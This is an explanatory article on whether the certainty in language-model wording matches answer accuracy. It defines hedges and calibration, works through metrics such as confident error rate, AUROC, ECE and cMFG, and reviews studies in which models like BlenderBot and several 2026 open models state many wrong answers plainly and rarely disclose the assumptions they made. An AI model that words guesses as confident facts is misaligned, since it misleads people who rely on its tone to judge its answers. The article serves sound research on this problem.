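# Mismatch between assertive tone and answer accuracy in language models

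## What it means for tone to match accuracy

Many people now ask language models factual questions, usually through products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The answers vary in both accuracy and how certain they sound, and a reader who cannot check the facts has little besides tone to judge them by. Researchers who study the mismatch between tone and accuracy measure how well the certainty of an answer's wording predicts whether the answer is true. They usually find a weak link. Firm answers are right somewhat more often than hesitant ones, but a large share of false answers sound just as firm as true ones.

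The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila. A model asked for it could answer hesitantly ("I'm not certain, but maybe it's Port Vila"), flatly ("It's Port Vila") or with emphasis ("I'm sure it's Port Vila"), and all three replies would be correct. If the model named Luganville, the country's second-largest city, in the same three sentences, all three would be false, but their tone would be unchanged. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested two of these six combinations of tone and accuracy on readers, using a scripted assistant that hedged the true answer in one condition and insisted on the false one in another. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a similar manipulation, which randomly gave explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not they contained an error. Tone and truth can therefore vary independently, but how far they do so in answers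 that models write unaided has to be measured.

### Decisiveness, hedges, boosters and plain statements

An assertive tone is one with high decisiveness, meaning that the answer sounds certain from its wording alone. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give to a claim being true after seeing only the question and the response. It applies to each claim separately, since one reply can mix firm and doubtful claims. In the paper's example, a response calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Only the claim about his occupation is decisive.

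A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "possibly". A booster, which some papers call a "strengthener", signals certainty, such as "definitely". Linguists call both epistemic markers. Zhou and colleagues collected 105 different hedges and 76 different boosters from the output of nine models, along with phrases that fell between the two.

An answer with neither hedges nor boosters is a plain statement, and it counts as confident. In ordinary conversation, speakers are expected to mention their doubts, so listeners take a plain statement as a sign of confidence. Readers in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues relied on plain statements nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on boosted ones. Models follow the same convention when they write. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models to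 phrase one answer at several levels of confidence. In a sample they print, eight of the ten "high confidence" versions are plain statements, and the other two only add "exactly" or "precisely". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the convention in their scoring instructions, which say to rate short answers without hedges towards 100 out of 100.

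Not every study draws the line there, and the choice can greatly change the results. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) grouped plain statements with answers containing "likely" or "generally" in a middle category called "qualified", and reserved "assertive" for answers with words such as "definitely". Under that coding, 2.1 percent of wrong answers were assertive and 73.2 percent were qualified. The 2.1 percent figure is far too low as a measure of how many errors sound confident, because it excludes plain statements.

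Readers also disagree about how much certainty a phrase expresses. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews older surveys in which people ranked "possible" consistently among probability words but disagreed about its value, with some putting it near zero and others near 50 percent. Tao and colleagues make the same point with "I believe the answer is apple", which one person might reasonably read as 30 percent certain and another as 70 percent. A decisiveness score therefore averages differing judgments, or imitates such an average when researchers use a second language model as the reader, as they often do. Small differences in score between two phrasings probably mean little.

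### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question. If the software picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, the answer can vary from run to run, and the amount of variation is informative.

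In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Any one of these replies, seen alone, looks like a fact that somebody looked up, but the three different dates show that the model was guessing.

Researchers use this kind of variation to estimate internal confidence, meaning how strongly the model favors an answer. Yona and colleagues drew 20 more answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. For example, "1962" contradicts "August 4, 1961", but "1961" does not. Researchers can also use the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens, if the company that runs the model discloses them. Both methods give only estimates, and agreement among answers measures consistency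 more than knowledge, since a model that has learned a common mistake may well repeat it in all 20 answers.

When a language model generates an answer, nothing forces its wording to reflect how its probability is spread across the candidates. A model may divide its probability among a dozen dates, yet it can still write the same sentence around whichever date it produces. A hedge appears when training has made hedging words likely in that situation.

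Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on instructions paired with suitable responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers a question where a base model might add more questions. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the people comparing answers see the phrasing as well as the content, this stage can change a model's tone without giving it new information.

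### Three relations

Once internal confidence is in the picture, the phrase "tone matches accuracy" turns out to cover three different comparisons.

| Comparison | Name | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wording against truth | Linguistic calibration | Answers that sound 70 percent certain are right about 70 percent of the time |
| Wording against internal confidence | Faithful calibration | Answers that sound doubtful are the ones the model would often contradict if asked again |
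| Internal confidence against truth | Calibration of the model's own probabilities | Answers with 70 percent internal confidence are right about 70 percent of the time |

Suppose a model answers "Luganville" every time it is asked the same question, without hedging, and the answer is false. Its wording still matches its internal confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. More careful hedging would not help, because the model has no internal doubt to express.

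Kalai's birthday went wrong in another way. The scatter of dates was a fair warning that each was probably false, so internal confidence was appropriately low. A bare date conveyed none of this. (The prompt asked for a date in a fixed format, which left no room for a hedge, though it did allow the model to decline.)

A model can also sound less certain than its accuracy warrants. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 answered a two-option question about how to bring on a sneeze. The model consistently chose the correct option, looking into sunlight, across repeated samples, but used phrases such as "not completely confident". Its internal confidence was appropriate for a correct answer, but its wording was too tentative.

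Yona, Geva and Matias consider a set of answers in which a model has 60 percent internal confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. If the model states every answer without hedging, 40 percent of its answers are wrong but sound confident. If it hedges every answer to sound 60 percent certain, its wording matches both its internal confidence and its average accuracy. A reader still cannot tell which answers are wrong, because they all carry the same hedge. Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability of a signal to separate right answers from wrong ones.

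A model's wording tends to be a poorer signal of whether its answer is correct than agreement among its repeated answers, though the gap depends on the questions. Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three question sets and scored how well each signal separated correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On reading-comprehension questions, wording scored 0.50 against 0.65 for agreement. On a broad set of exam questions, it scored 0.54 against 0.65. The scores were nearly equal on TruthfulQA, a test that draws on common misconceptions, at 0.62 against 0.64. Agreement was only a mediocre guide, so wording that matched it exactly would still have misled readers fairly often.

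Papers sometimes switch between comparing a model's tone with its accuracy and comparing it with the model's confidence. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, introduce "epistemic calibration" as a fit between a model's assertive language and its "actual reliability or correctness". In the next sentence, they require the language to fit the model's confidence in its own predictions. The two requirements are equivalent only when that confidence is accurate.

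### Tone and stated confidence

Stated confidence is the number or fixed label a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes a typical prompt, sent after the model has answered a question, that tells it to output only an integer from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be correct. People looking up a fact seldom send such a follow-up, so they judge the answer by its prose.

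*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's confidence rating is more generated text, not a reading taken from inside the model, and that a model has learned how people express confidence without learning how often they are right when they do. The ratings can differ greatly from the model's probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models answered between 16 and 29 percent of a set of hard ten-option questions correctly. Their average ratings were 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they assigned to their answers. In other comparisons, the ratings are the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to method, because which signal looks better can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers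 stay the same.

A model's confidence rating also can't stand in for its tone. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on short stories, such as one about a stamp hidden in one of three cases. In 300 of the stories the clues left the answer open, so a firm reply was a mistake. The model responded to these same stories in three different forms. When it had to complete a sentence with words such as "is" or "might be", it was wrongly certain in 14 percent of the stories. When it could reply "I don't know", it still gave a firm answer in 27 percent. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it was wrongly certain in 80 percent. A rating of 4 counted as uncertain, so a looser definition of certainty could only have raised that last figure. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, since the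 test covered one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Among larger models, tone can track accuracy either better or worse than numerical confidence ratings do. Tao and colleagues compared the two on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and counted a refusal as zero confidence. GPT-5's unprompted wording separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (0.50), while its ratings scored 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.62 for wording and 0.49 for ratings. Ranking the two models by their ratings alone would therefore give the wrong order for tone.

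Many studies nonetheless measure the rating, and other writers cite them as if they had measured tone. The vocabulary makes this confusion easy, since "verbalized confidence" can mean confidence expressed in words or in numbers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* at one point calls its ratings "natural-language confidence". Sadi and colleagues complain that most work on verbal uncertainty prompts the model for a confidence statement, whereas ordinary users see the hedging it produces unprompted.

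In a middle case, the prompt tells the model to hedge its answer if it is unsure. The model then shows how decisive it is through the tone of its prose, but this is not the prose a user gets by default. Such an experiment shows how a model can adjust its wording when asked, and it may adjust its wording much less without the instruction.

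## How the match between wording and accuracy is measured

Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 600 right. It hedges 60 of the right answers and 100 of the 400 wrong ones, and states the rest plainly.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 540 | 300 | 840 |
| Hedged | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The example is invented but realistic. In it, 25 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones contain hedges. Sadi and colleagues found rates of 24.7 and 11.1 percent when they put 142 questions to five open models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Researchers summarize such a table in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same 1,000 answers.

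### Confident error rate and unhedged errors

The confident error rate is the share of confidently worded answers that are false. Plain statements count as confident, so in the example

$$\text{confident error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong unhedged answers}}{\text{all unhedged answers}} = \frac{300}{840} \approx 0.357$$

or 35.7 percent. Hedged answers are wrong 100 times out of 160, or 62.5 percent of the time, so a hedge is a useful warning when it appears. Sadi and colleagues found a similar gap, with errors in 40.2 percent of unhedged answers and 64.0 percent of hedged ones.

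Papers also report the share of errors that carry no hedge:

$$\text{share of errors without a hedge} = \frac{\text{wrong unhedged answers}}{\text{all wrong answers}} = \frac{300}{400} = 0.75$$

In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3 percent of the model's wrong answers were unhedged. It is easy to mistake this for the share of unhedged answers that were wrong, which in the example is just over a third. The model left 84 percent of all its answers unhedged, so if it had hedged at random, about 84 percent of its wrong answers would have been unhedged. The actual figure is modestly better.

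A confident error rate is hard to interpret without the model's overall accuracy. If the model in the example never hedged, its confident error rate would equal its overall error rate of 40 percent, so its hedging lowers the rate by only about four points. The rate also depends on how hard the questions are, even when the model's wording habits stay the same. In the next table, the model always hedges 10 percent of its right answers and 25 percent of its wrong ones, and only its accuracy changes.

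| Accuracy | Overall error rate | Confident error rate | Error rate of hedged answers | Share of errors without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 8.5% | 21.7% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 35.7% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 76.9% | 90.9% | 75% |

The model's wording is equally informative in all three rows, although the confident error rates alone could suggest that it is far more careful with its wording on easy questions. A different model that was right 90 percent of the time and never hedged would have a confident error rate of 10 percent, much better than 35.7 percent, but its tone would give no information about which answers were right.

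A model can also lower its confident error rate by hedging almost everything. If it stated only ten answers plainly, all of them correct, the rate would be zero, but readers would still not know which of the other 990 answers were right. The same problem arises when models decline to answer. Sadi and colleagues therefore report both "selective risk", the error rate among the questions a model attempts, and "coverage", the share of questions it attempts. For a reader who ignores every hedged answer, the confident error rate is the selective risk, and coverage in the earlier example is 84 percent.

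Studies treat refusals in incompatible ways. Sadi and colleagues leave them out of the error rates, Yona and colleagues leave them out of their scores entirely, and Tao and colleagues count them as zero confidence. By contrast, the scoring instructions in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) give maximum decisiveness to a reply that avoids the question, and rate "not enough information" at 1.0. A model that often declines to answer could therefore look very doubtful under Tao and colleagues' convention and very firm under Gani, Meskin and colleagues' convention.

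### AUROC

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one sounds more certain, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{right answer sounds firmer}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both sound equally firm})$$

In the example, 90 percent of right answers have no hedge and 25 percent of wrong answers have one, so the right answer sounds firmer in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5 percent of pairs. The wrong answer sounds firmer in 7.5 percent. The remaining 70 percent are ties, nearly all between two answers without a hedge. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.225 + 0.35 = 0.575, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

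When there are only two levels of wording, the formula reduces to 0.5 plus half the difference between the two hedging rates. Overall accuracy does not affect the result, so all three rows of the previous table have an AUROC of 0.575. AUROC is therefore fairer than the confident error rate for comparing models that differ in knowledge. Sadi and colleagues obtained 0.56 with three levels of wording. Their two hedging rates alone would give 0.57, so treating words like "definitely" as a separate level did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

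AUROC can be low even when hedges are quite informative. In the example, 62.5 percent of hedged answers are wrong, compared with 35.7 percent of unhedged ones. The AUROC is low mainly because hedges are rare. Even if the model had placed all 160 hedges on wrong answers, another 240 wrong answers would have been unhedged, just like the right answers, and the AUROC would have been only 0.70.

### Expected calibration error

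To say whether wording is calibrated, researchers first have to turn it into probabilities. Suppose readers take an unhedged answer to be 95 percent certain and a hedged one to be 50 percent certain. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by the confidence they convey, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

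$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers and n<sub>b</sub> the number in group b. The unhedged answers are right 64.3 percent of the time and the hedged ones 37.5 percent, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.84 \times |0.643 - 0.95| + 0.16 \times |0.375 - 0.50| \approx 0.28$$

Readers' expectations are off by 28 percentage points on average. Nearly all of this comes from the plain statements, which have the larger gap and make up most of the answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that weighting each gap by its share of the answers makes ECE unreliable for comparing models, because the result depends heavily on which confidence levels each model uses most.

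The result depends just as much on the probabilities assigned to the phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases. It places "possible" between 40 and 55 percent, "likely" between 55 and 70, and "very likely" between 80 and 90. Readers who interpret the phrases differently would produce a different result. If they took the unhedged answers in the example as 85 percent certain and the hedged ones as 40 percent, the ECE would fall from 0.28 to 0.18, even though the answers were the same.

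Yeh and colleagues try to capture this disagreement by representing the confidence a reply conveys as a distribution of readers' impressions, with a mean and a degree of agreement. They also propose a score for single replies, "faithfulness divergence", which is the distance the distribution moves when updated with the truth, multiplied by the degree of agreement. The score averaged 2.93 for a group of wrong answers that sounded 81 percent certain, with readers in close agreement, and 0.49 for another group of wrong answers that sounded 66 percent certain and left readers divided. Most papers use "faithful" to mean that wording matches the model's internal confidence, but this score compares wording with the truth.

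### Why calibration and discrimination come apart

Small changes to the example can fix one property and leave the other as it was, or even make it worse.

| Situation | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.28 | 0.575 |
| Same answers, but readers have learned to take unhedged ones as 64.3% certain and hedged ones as 37.5% | 0 | 0.575 |
| Every answer carries a phrase that readers take as 60% certain | 0 | 0.5 |
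| The model hedges all 400 errors and no right answer; readers take unhedged answers as 95% certain and hedged ones as 50% | 0.23 | 1 |

In the second row, readers have learned how much to trust each kind of wording, so calibration is perfect, but right and wrong answers are as hard to tell apart as before. The third row is the uniform 60 percent hedge described earlier, with perfect calibration and no discrimination. In the last row, the wording separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the ECE is only slightly better than in the original example because readers give the hedged answers a 50 percent chance of being right and all of them are wrong.

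Calibration is usually easier to repair than ranking. If a model sounds more confident when its answers are more likely to be correct, but is too confident overall, readers or software can learn to discount its tone. But discounting cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones if they all sound equally confident. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends using worded confidence to rank or weight answers, but not as a probability, when tests on held-out questions show that it is associated with correctness.

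### Accuracy per marker

Researchers can avoid guessing what readers make of a phrase by checking how often the model is right when it uses it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define the accuracy of a marker W for a given model and question set as

$$\text{accuracy}(W) = \frac{\text{right answers containing } W}{\text{all answers containing } W}$$

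Suppose 100 of the hedged answers in the example contain "I think", and 45 of those are right, while the other 60 contain "possibly", and 15 of those are right. Then accuracy is 45 percent for "I think" and 25 percent for "possibly", compared with 64.3 percent for plain statements. Accuracy falls as the wording becomes less certain, as it should, even if most people take "I think" to mean better odds than 45 percent.

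The paper then uses each marker's past accuracy as a forecast for new answers that contain it, and computes the ECE of those forecasts. On new questions from the same set, the error averaged 8 percentage points over seven models. On questions from other sets it averaged 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points the models achieved by stating their confidence as a number. A marker's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy on the whole set, so no fixed table of accuracy by marker can hold across sets of very different difficulty. In the invented example, with unchanged hedging habits, a hedged answer is right 78 percent of the time when overall accuracy is 90 percent, and 9 percent of the time when it is 20 percent.

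Accuracy is also hard to estimate for rare markers. Liu, Zong and colleagues exclude markers that occur fewer than ten times from their main analysis of individual markers, but ten is still very few. If five of ten answers containing a marker are correct, the marker's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percent. The paper's main conclusions still held with minimums of 50 and 100.

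In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) apply the same idea to internal confidence. For each marker, they average the model's internal confidence over the sentences where the marker appears, and they count the absence of a hedge as a marker too. This tests whether a model uses markers consistently by its own standards, even if people would read them differently.

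### Faithfulness and cMFG

The most common score for faithful calibration comes from Yona and colleagues. For a response that makes n claims, with decisiveness D and internal confidence C for each,

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|$$

Suppose the model answers one of the 1,000 questions another 20 times and contradicts its original answer in 8 of them, so its internal confidence is 0.6. If the original answer was a plain statement that sounds 95 percent certain, F is 0.65. If a hedge made it sound 50 percent certain, F is 0.90. F doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so it can't be calculated from the example's counts of right and wrong answers.

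A simple average of F over all answers would favor models that are sure of themselves. If a model always sounds completely certain, its average F equals its average internal confidence, so it would score higher on easy questions without any change in its wording. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average F within each bin, and then average the ten results with equal weight. They call the outcome conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG:

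$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \bar{F}_j$$

The equal weights make the score behave as if the model's internal confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1. That makes it easy to work out what simple strategies would score. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness d, whatever its internal confidence c, then

$$\text{cMFG}(d) = 1 - \int_0^1 |d - c|\,dc = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

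A model that always sounds certain has d = 1 and scores 0.5, while one that always sounds 50 percent sure has d = 0.5 and scores 0.75. Readers learn no more from the second model than from the first. It scores higher because 0.5 is in the middle of the scale, so it is never very far from the true confidence.

| Strategy | cMFG | Does decisiveness follow internal confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Always sounds certain | 0.50 | No |
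| Sounds either certain or completely doubtful, by coin flip | 0.50 | No |
| Picks any level of decisiveness from 0 to 1 at random | 0.67 | No |
| Always sounds 50% sure | 0.75 | No |
| Sounds less certain the more confident it is (D = 1 − C) | 0.50 | Yes, but in reverse |
| Decisiveness rises from 0.9 to 1 as confidence rises from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | Yes, in perfect order |
| Decisiveness equals confidence | 1.00 | Yes |

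Several papers nonetheless present 0.5 as the score for any uninformative wording. Yona and colleagues call it a baseline because they say two strategies that ignore confidence obtain it, always answering decisively and answering at a random level of decisiveness. Always answering decisively does score 0.5, but answering at a random level does so only if the choice is between the two extremes. A level drawn evenly from the whole scale scores 0.67. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues associate 0.5 with "random or constant" confidence, but this does not hold for constants between 0 and 1. Yona, Geva and Matias likewise equate 0.5 with decisiveness that is independent of confidence. Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the worst case for unrelated wording and 0 as the score for inverted wording, but exact inversion also scores 0.5. When all levels of confidence occur equally, the lowest possible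 score is 0.25, which a model would get by sounding certain whenever its confidence was below one half and completely doubtful whenever it was above.

Wording unrelated to internal confidence can therefore score anything from 0.5 to 0.75. The usual baseline is correct for a model that never hedges, but misleading once a model starts to hedge. Suppose the 160 hedges in the running example were placed without regard to internal confidence. With the same readings of 95 and 50 percent, the cMFG would be 0.84 × 0.5475 + 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.58. If the model hedged half its answers at random, it would reach 0.65. Improvements of this size are common when researchers ask models to express doubt. In the tests by Eikema and colleagues, three models rose from about 0.52 to between 0.55 and 0.59. Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the new hedges are in the right places. A score above 0.75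 can't come from indiscriminate hedging, provided the answers cover the full range of internal confidence.

Spearman's rank correlation fills this gap by ranking the answers by decisiveness and by internal confidence, then comparing the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It is undefined if every answer sounds equally decisive. Random hedging gets a correlation near 0 even when its cMFG is 0.65, and inverted wording gets −1 instead of an unremarkable 0.5. Reporting the correlation alone would be a mistake, because the model in the table whose decisiveness rises only from 0.9 to 1 has a perfect correlation even though readers would hardly notice the differences in its tone.

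Gani and colleagues got conflicting results from the two measures when they studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. They estimated a model's internal confidence by having it continue from the same point several times. Two of the models averaged 0.66 and 0.67 on a variant of cMFG, which seem like decent scores against a baseline of 0.5. But across all models and tasks, the average rank correlation between decisiveness and this kind of confidence was only 0.10. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) also reports rank correlations alongside cMFG scores, but these compare average decisiveness with average confidence across question sets, so they do not measure whether a model's tone follows its confidence from one answer to the next.

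Liu, Caciularu and colleagues designed the variant, cMFG*, to deal with empty bins. Many models rarely have low confidence, so some of their bins contain few answers or none, and researchers need a rule for filling the gaps. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1 and its wording matches perfectly, four of the ten bins score 1. Filling the other six with 0.5 lowers its cMFG to 0.70. Empty bins can also distort scores in ways the formula would otherwise rule out. *MetaFaith* lists several scores below 0.2, which are impossible when all ten bins contain answers.

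To avoid this, cMFG* puts the same number of answers in each bin, weights each bin by the width w of the confidence range it covers, and averages only over the range that the model actually uses:

$$\text{cMFG}^{*} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \bar{F}_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The model in the previous paragraph now gets the full score of 1, as it should. But the score for uninformative wording now depends on the model. If a model's internal confidence runs from 0.6 to 1, always sounding certain scores 0.80, and always sounding 80 percent sure scores 0.90. A cMFG* of 0.7 is therefore worse than never hedging for such a model, but better than the 0.50 that never hedging scores for a model whose confidence covers the full range. Readers need to know the range of a model's confidence to interpret its cMFG*, and preferably the rank correlation as well.

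### Scoring decisiveness

All these measures depend on a person or a model judging how certain each answer sounds. When Sadi and colleagues had two people sort answers into three levels of certainty, their agreement was at first only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 1.0 after the raters reread the definitions and scored the answers again, which shows that they had learned to apply the same rule, but not that ordinary readers would judge the answers the same way. When a language model is the judge, the quality of its scores depends heavily on the prompt. *MetaFaith* inserted hedges into 300 short answers and compared a judge model's scores with the average certainty that people in a survey had assigned to each hedge. The correlation was 0.67 with its new prompt and 0.21 with the prompt from Yona and colleagues, who had found general agreement with the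 same survey in a smaller check. On 800 longer texts that people had rated directly, the new prompt reached 0.68. Later judges did better on short answers. Gani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 in a similar test, and Eikema and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5 and their own labels for 100 answers. A judge with a correlation of only 0.21 would hide most of any real relation between tone and confidence, so a weak correlation in an early study may partly reflect poor scoring. Even the better figures leave some doubt about the most important distinction, between hedged and plain answers, because the short answers in the *MetaFaith* test all contained hedges and so could not show whether the judge rates plain statements as readers do.

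## Tests of the wording models choose on their own

People seldom ask a chatbot how sure it is. In the tests closest to everyday use, researchers therefore ask a model factual questions without mentioning confidence, then compare the tone of each reply with its correctness. Few studies do this. The earliest tested a chatbot that got nearly everything wrong, and the latest cover some of the strongest models of 2026.

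### BlenderBot

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues tested BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook built for small talk and trained on Reddit conversations, in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020; journal version 2022). BlenderBot was a poor source of facts. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, it answered feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

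The researchers asked BlenderBot 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, without giving it any reference material. Three crowd workers judged each reply. For tone, they chose between "DK" (admits not knowing), "LO" (expresses uncertainty) and "HI" (answers confidently). For correctness, they chose between right, right with a false addition, wrong, and absurd or missing. The researchers later merged these four categories into right and wrong. Replies that ignored the question got a separate label.

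Tone was much harder to judge than correctness. In a separate sample of 2,000 replies, all three workers agreed on tone for 44 percent of replies and on correctness for 94 percent. Much of the disagreement was probably over which of the two doubtful labels to use. BlenderBot was set to write at least 20 tokens, so it could not simply say "I don't know". Asked how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, it said it wasn't sure, then added that the film was based on a novel by James Fenimore Cooper. The distinction between confident replies and all others was clearer, and the main results depend on it.

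BlenderBot got 4.8 percent of the questions right. It answered 29 percent of them confidently, but only 14 percent of those confident answers were right, a confident error rate of 86 percent. Mielke and colleagues rightly call this poor calibration, and they built a version whose tone followed a separate estimate of correctness. But the same figures imply that BlenderBot's other replies were right only about 1 percent of the time. A confident reply was therefore more than ten times as likely to be right as any other, and the AUROC works out to about 0.78.

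That score is high partly because many of the doubtful replies contained no answer and so counted as wrong. About a third of the replies were classed as "admits not knowing", and without them the AUROC would still be at least about 0.70. The type of question also contributed, since questions that opened with "Who" or "Which" tended to draw both more errors and more doubt. Taken at face value, BlenderBot's tone was badly misleading, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the tone of most later models does.

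### Questions with a detail missing

Sadi and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test, registering their hypotheses before scoring any replies. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Of the 142 questions, 78 covered general knowledge and 64 either covered specialist topics such as clinical medicine or came from TruthfulQA.

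Each model answered every question in two forms, one complete and one that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?", with the expected answer unchanged. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention certainty. Two of the researchers then scored correctness and tone without being told which model had written each answer.

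A sensible reply to the shortened question is to ask which chief the user means. The models asked this or declined to answer about a third of the time, and the rate varied little between them. The rest of the time, they picked a chief and answered.

| | Complete question | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that gave no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
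| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |

For both forms combined, these rates are the 24.7 and 11.1 percent given earlier, with an AUROC of 0.56. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for differences between questions and models, the odds of a hedge were about 2.5 times as high on a wrong answer as on a right one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9).

The models' wording was a much weaker sign that they were guessing. Removing the key detail from a question raised the error rate by 13 percentage points but raised the share of wrong answers with a hedge by only five, a change small enough to be due to chance. The published rates imply that about 35 percent of unhedged answers were wrong when the question was complete and about 49 percent when it was not. The models also rarely revealed what they had assumed. A text search of the 471 answers to incomplete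 questions found only 27 that named the assumed person or thing or noted that something was missing.

The models hedged more often overall when a detail was missing, in about 22 percent of answers compared with 14 percent. Hedging rose more among guesses that turned out right than among wrong ones, so the extra hedges hardly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Hedging the correct guesses was not a fault, since a lucky guess should be hedged as much as an unlucky one.

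The share of wrong answers given without a hedge ranged from 61 percent for Gemma 4 to 83 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemma 4 might be better at hedging the answers it gets wrong, or it might just hedge more often overall. The published table doesn't show which is true, because it omits how often each model hedged its right answers.

### How far to trust these figures

The "qualified" category covers both plain statements and words like "likely", so some of the 75.3 percent of errors counted as unhedged expressed mild doubt. If such words were more common in wrong answers, a finer scale would have shown a stronger link between tone and accuracy. The raters agreed poorly on tone at first and had to rescore it. They also judged correctness, and knowing that an answer was wrong may have made it sound more doubtful to them, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

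A correction to the labels matters more. Both raters had at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, including one that began "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". Before running the analysis, Sadi and colleagues reviewed the doubtful cases with the help of an AI assistant and reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. Because such replies are full of hedging, counting them as errors would probably have made hedging look like a much better sign of a wrong answer, especially on the incomplete questions. An earlier release used the uncorrected labels, so its figures should not be cited.

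The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which could well have weakened the link between wording and accuracy. When Tao and colleagues raised GPT-5 from minimal reasoning to its default level, which added about 1,000 tokens per question, its unprompted wording became a substantially better guide to its accuracy. The request for concise answers may also have discouraged hedging, as may Tao and colleagues' request for "at most one sentence".

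### Larger and newer models

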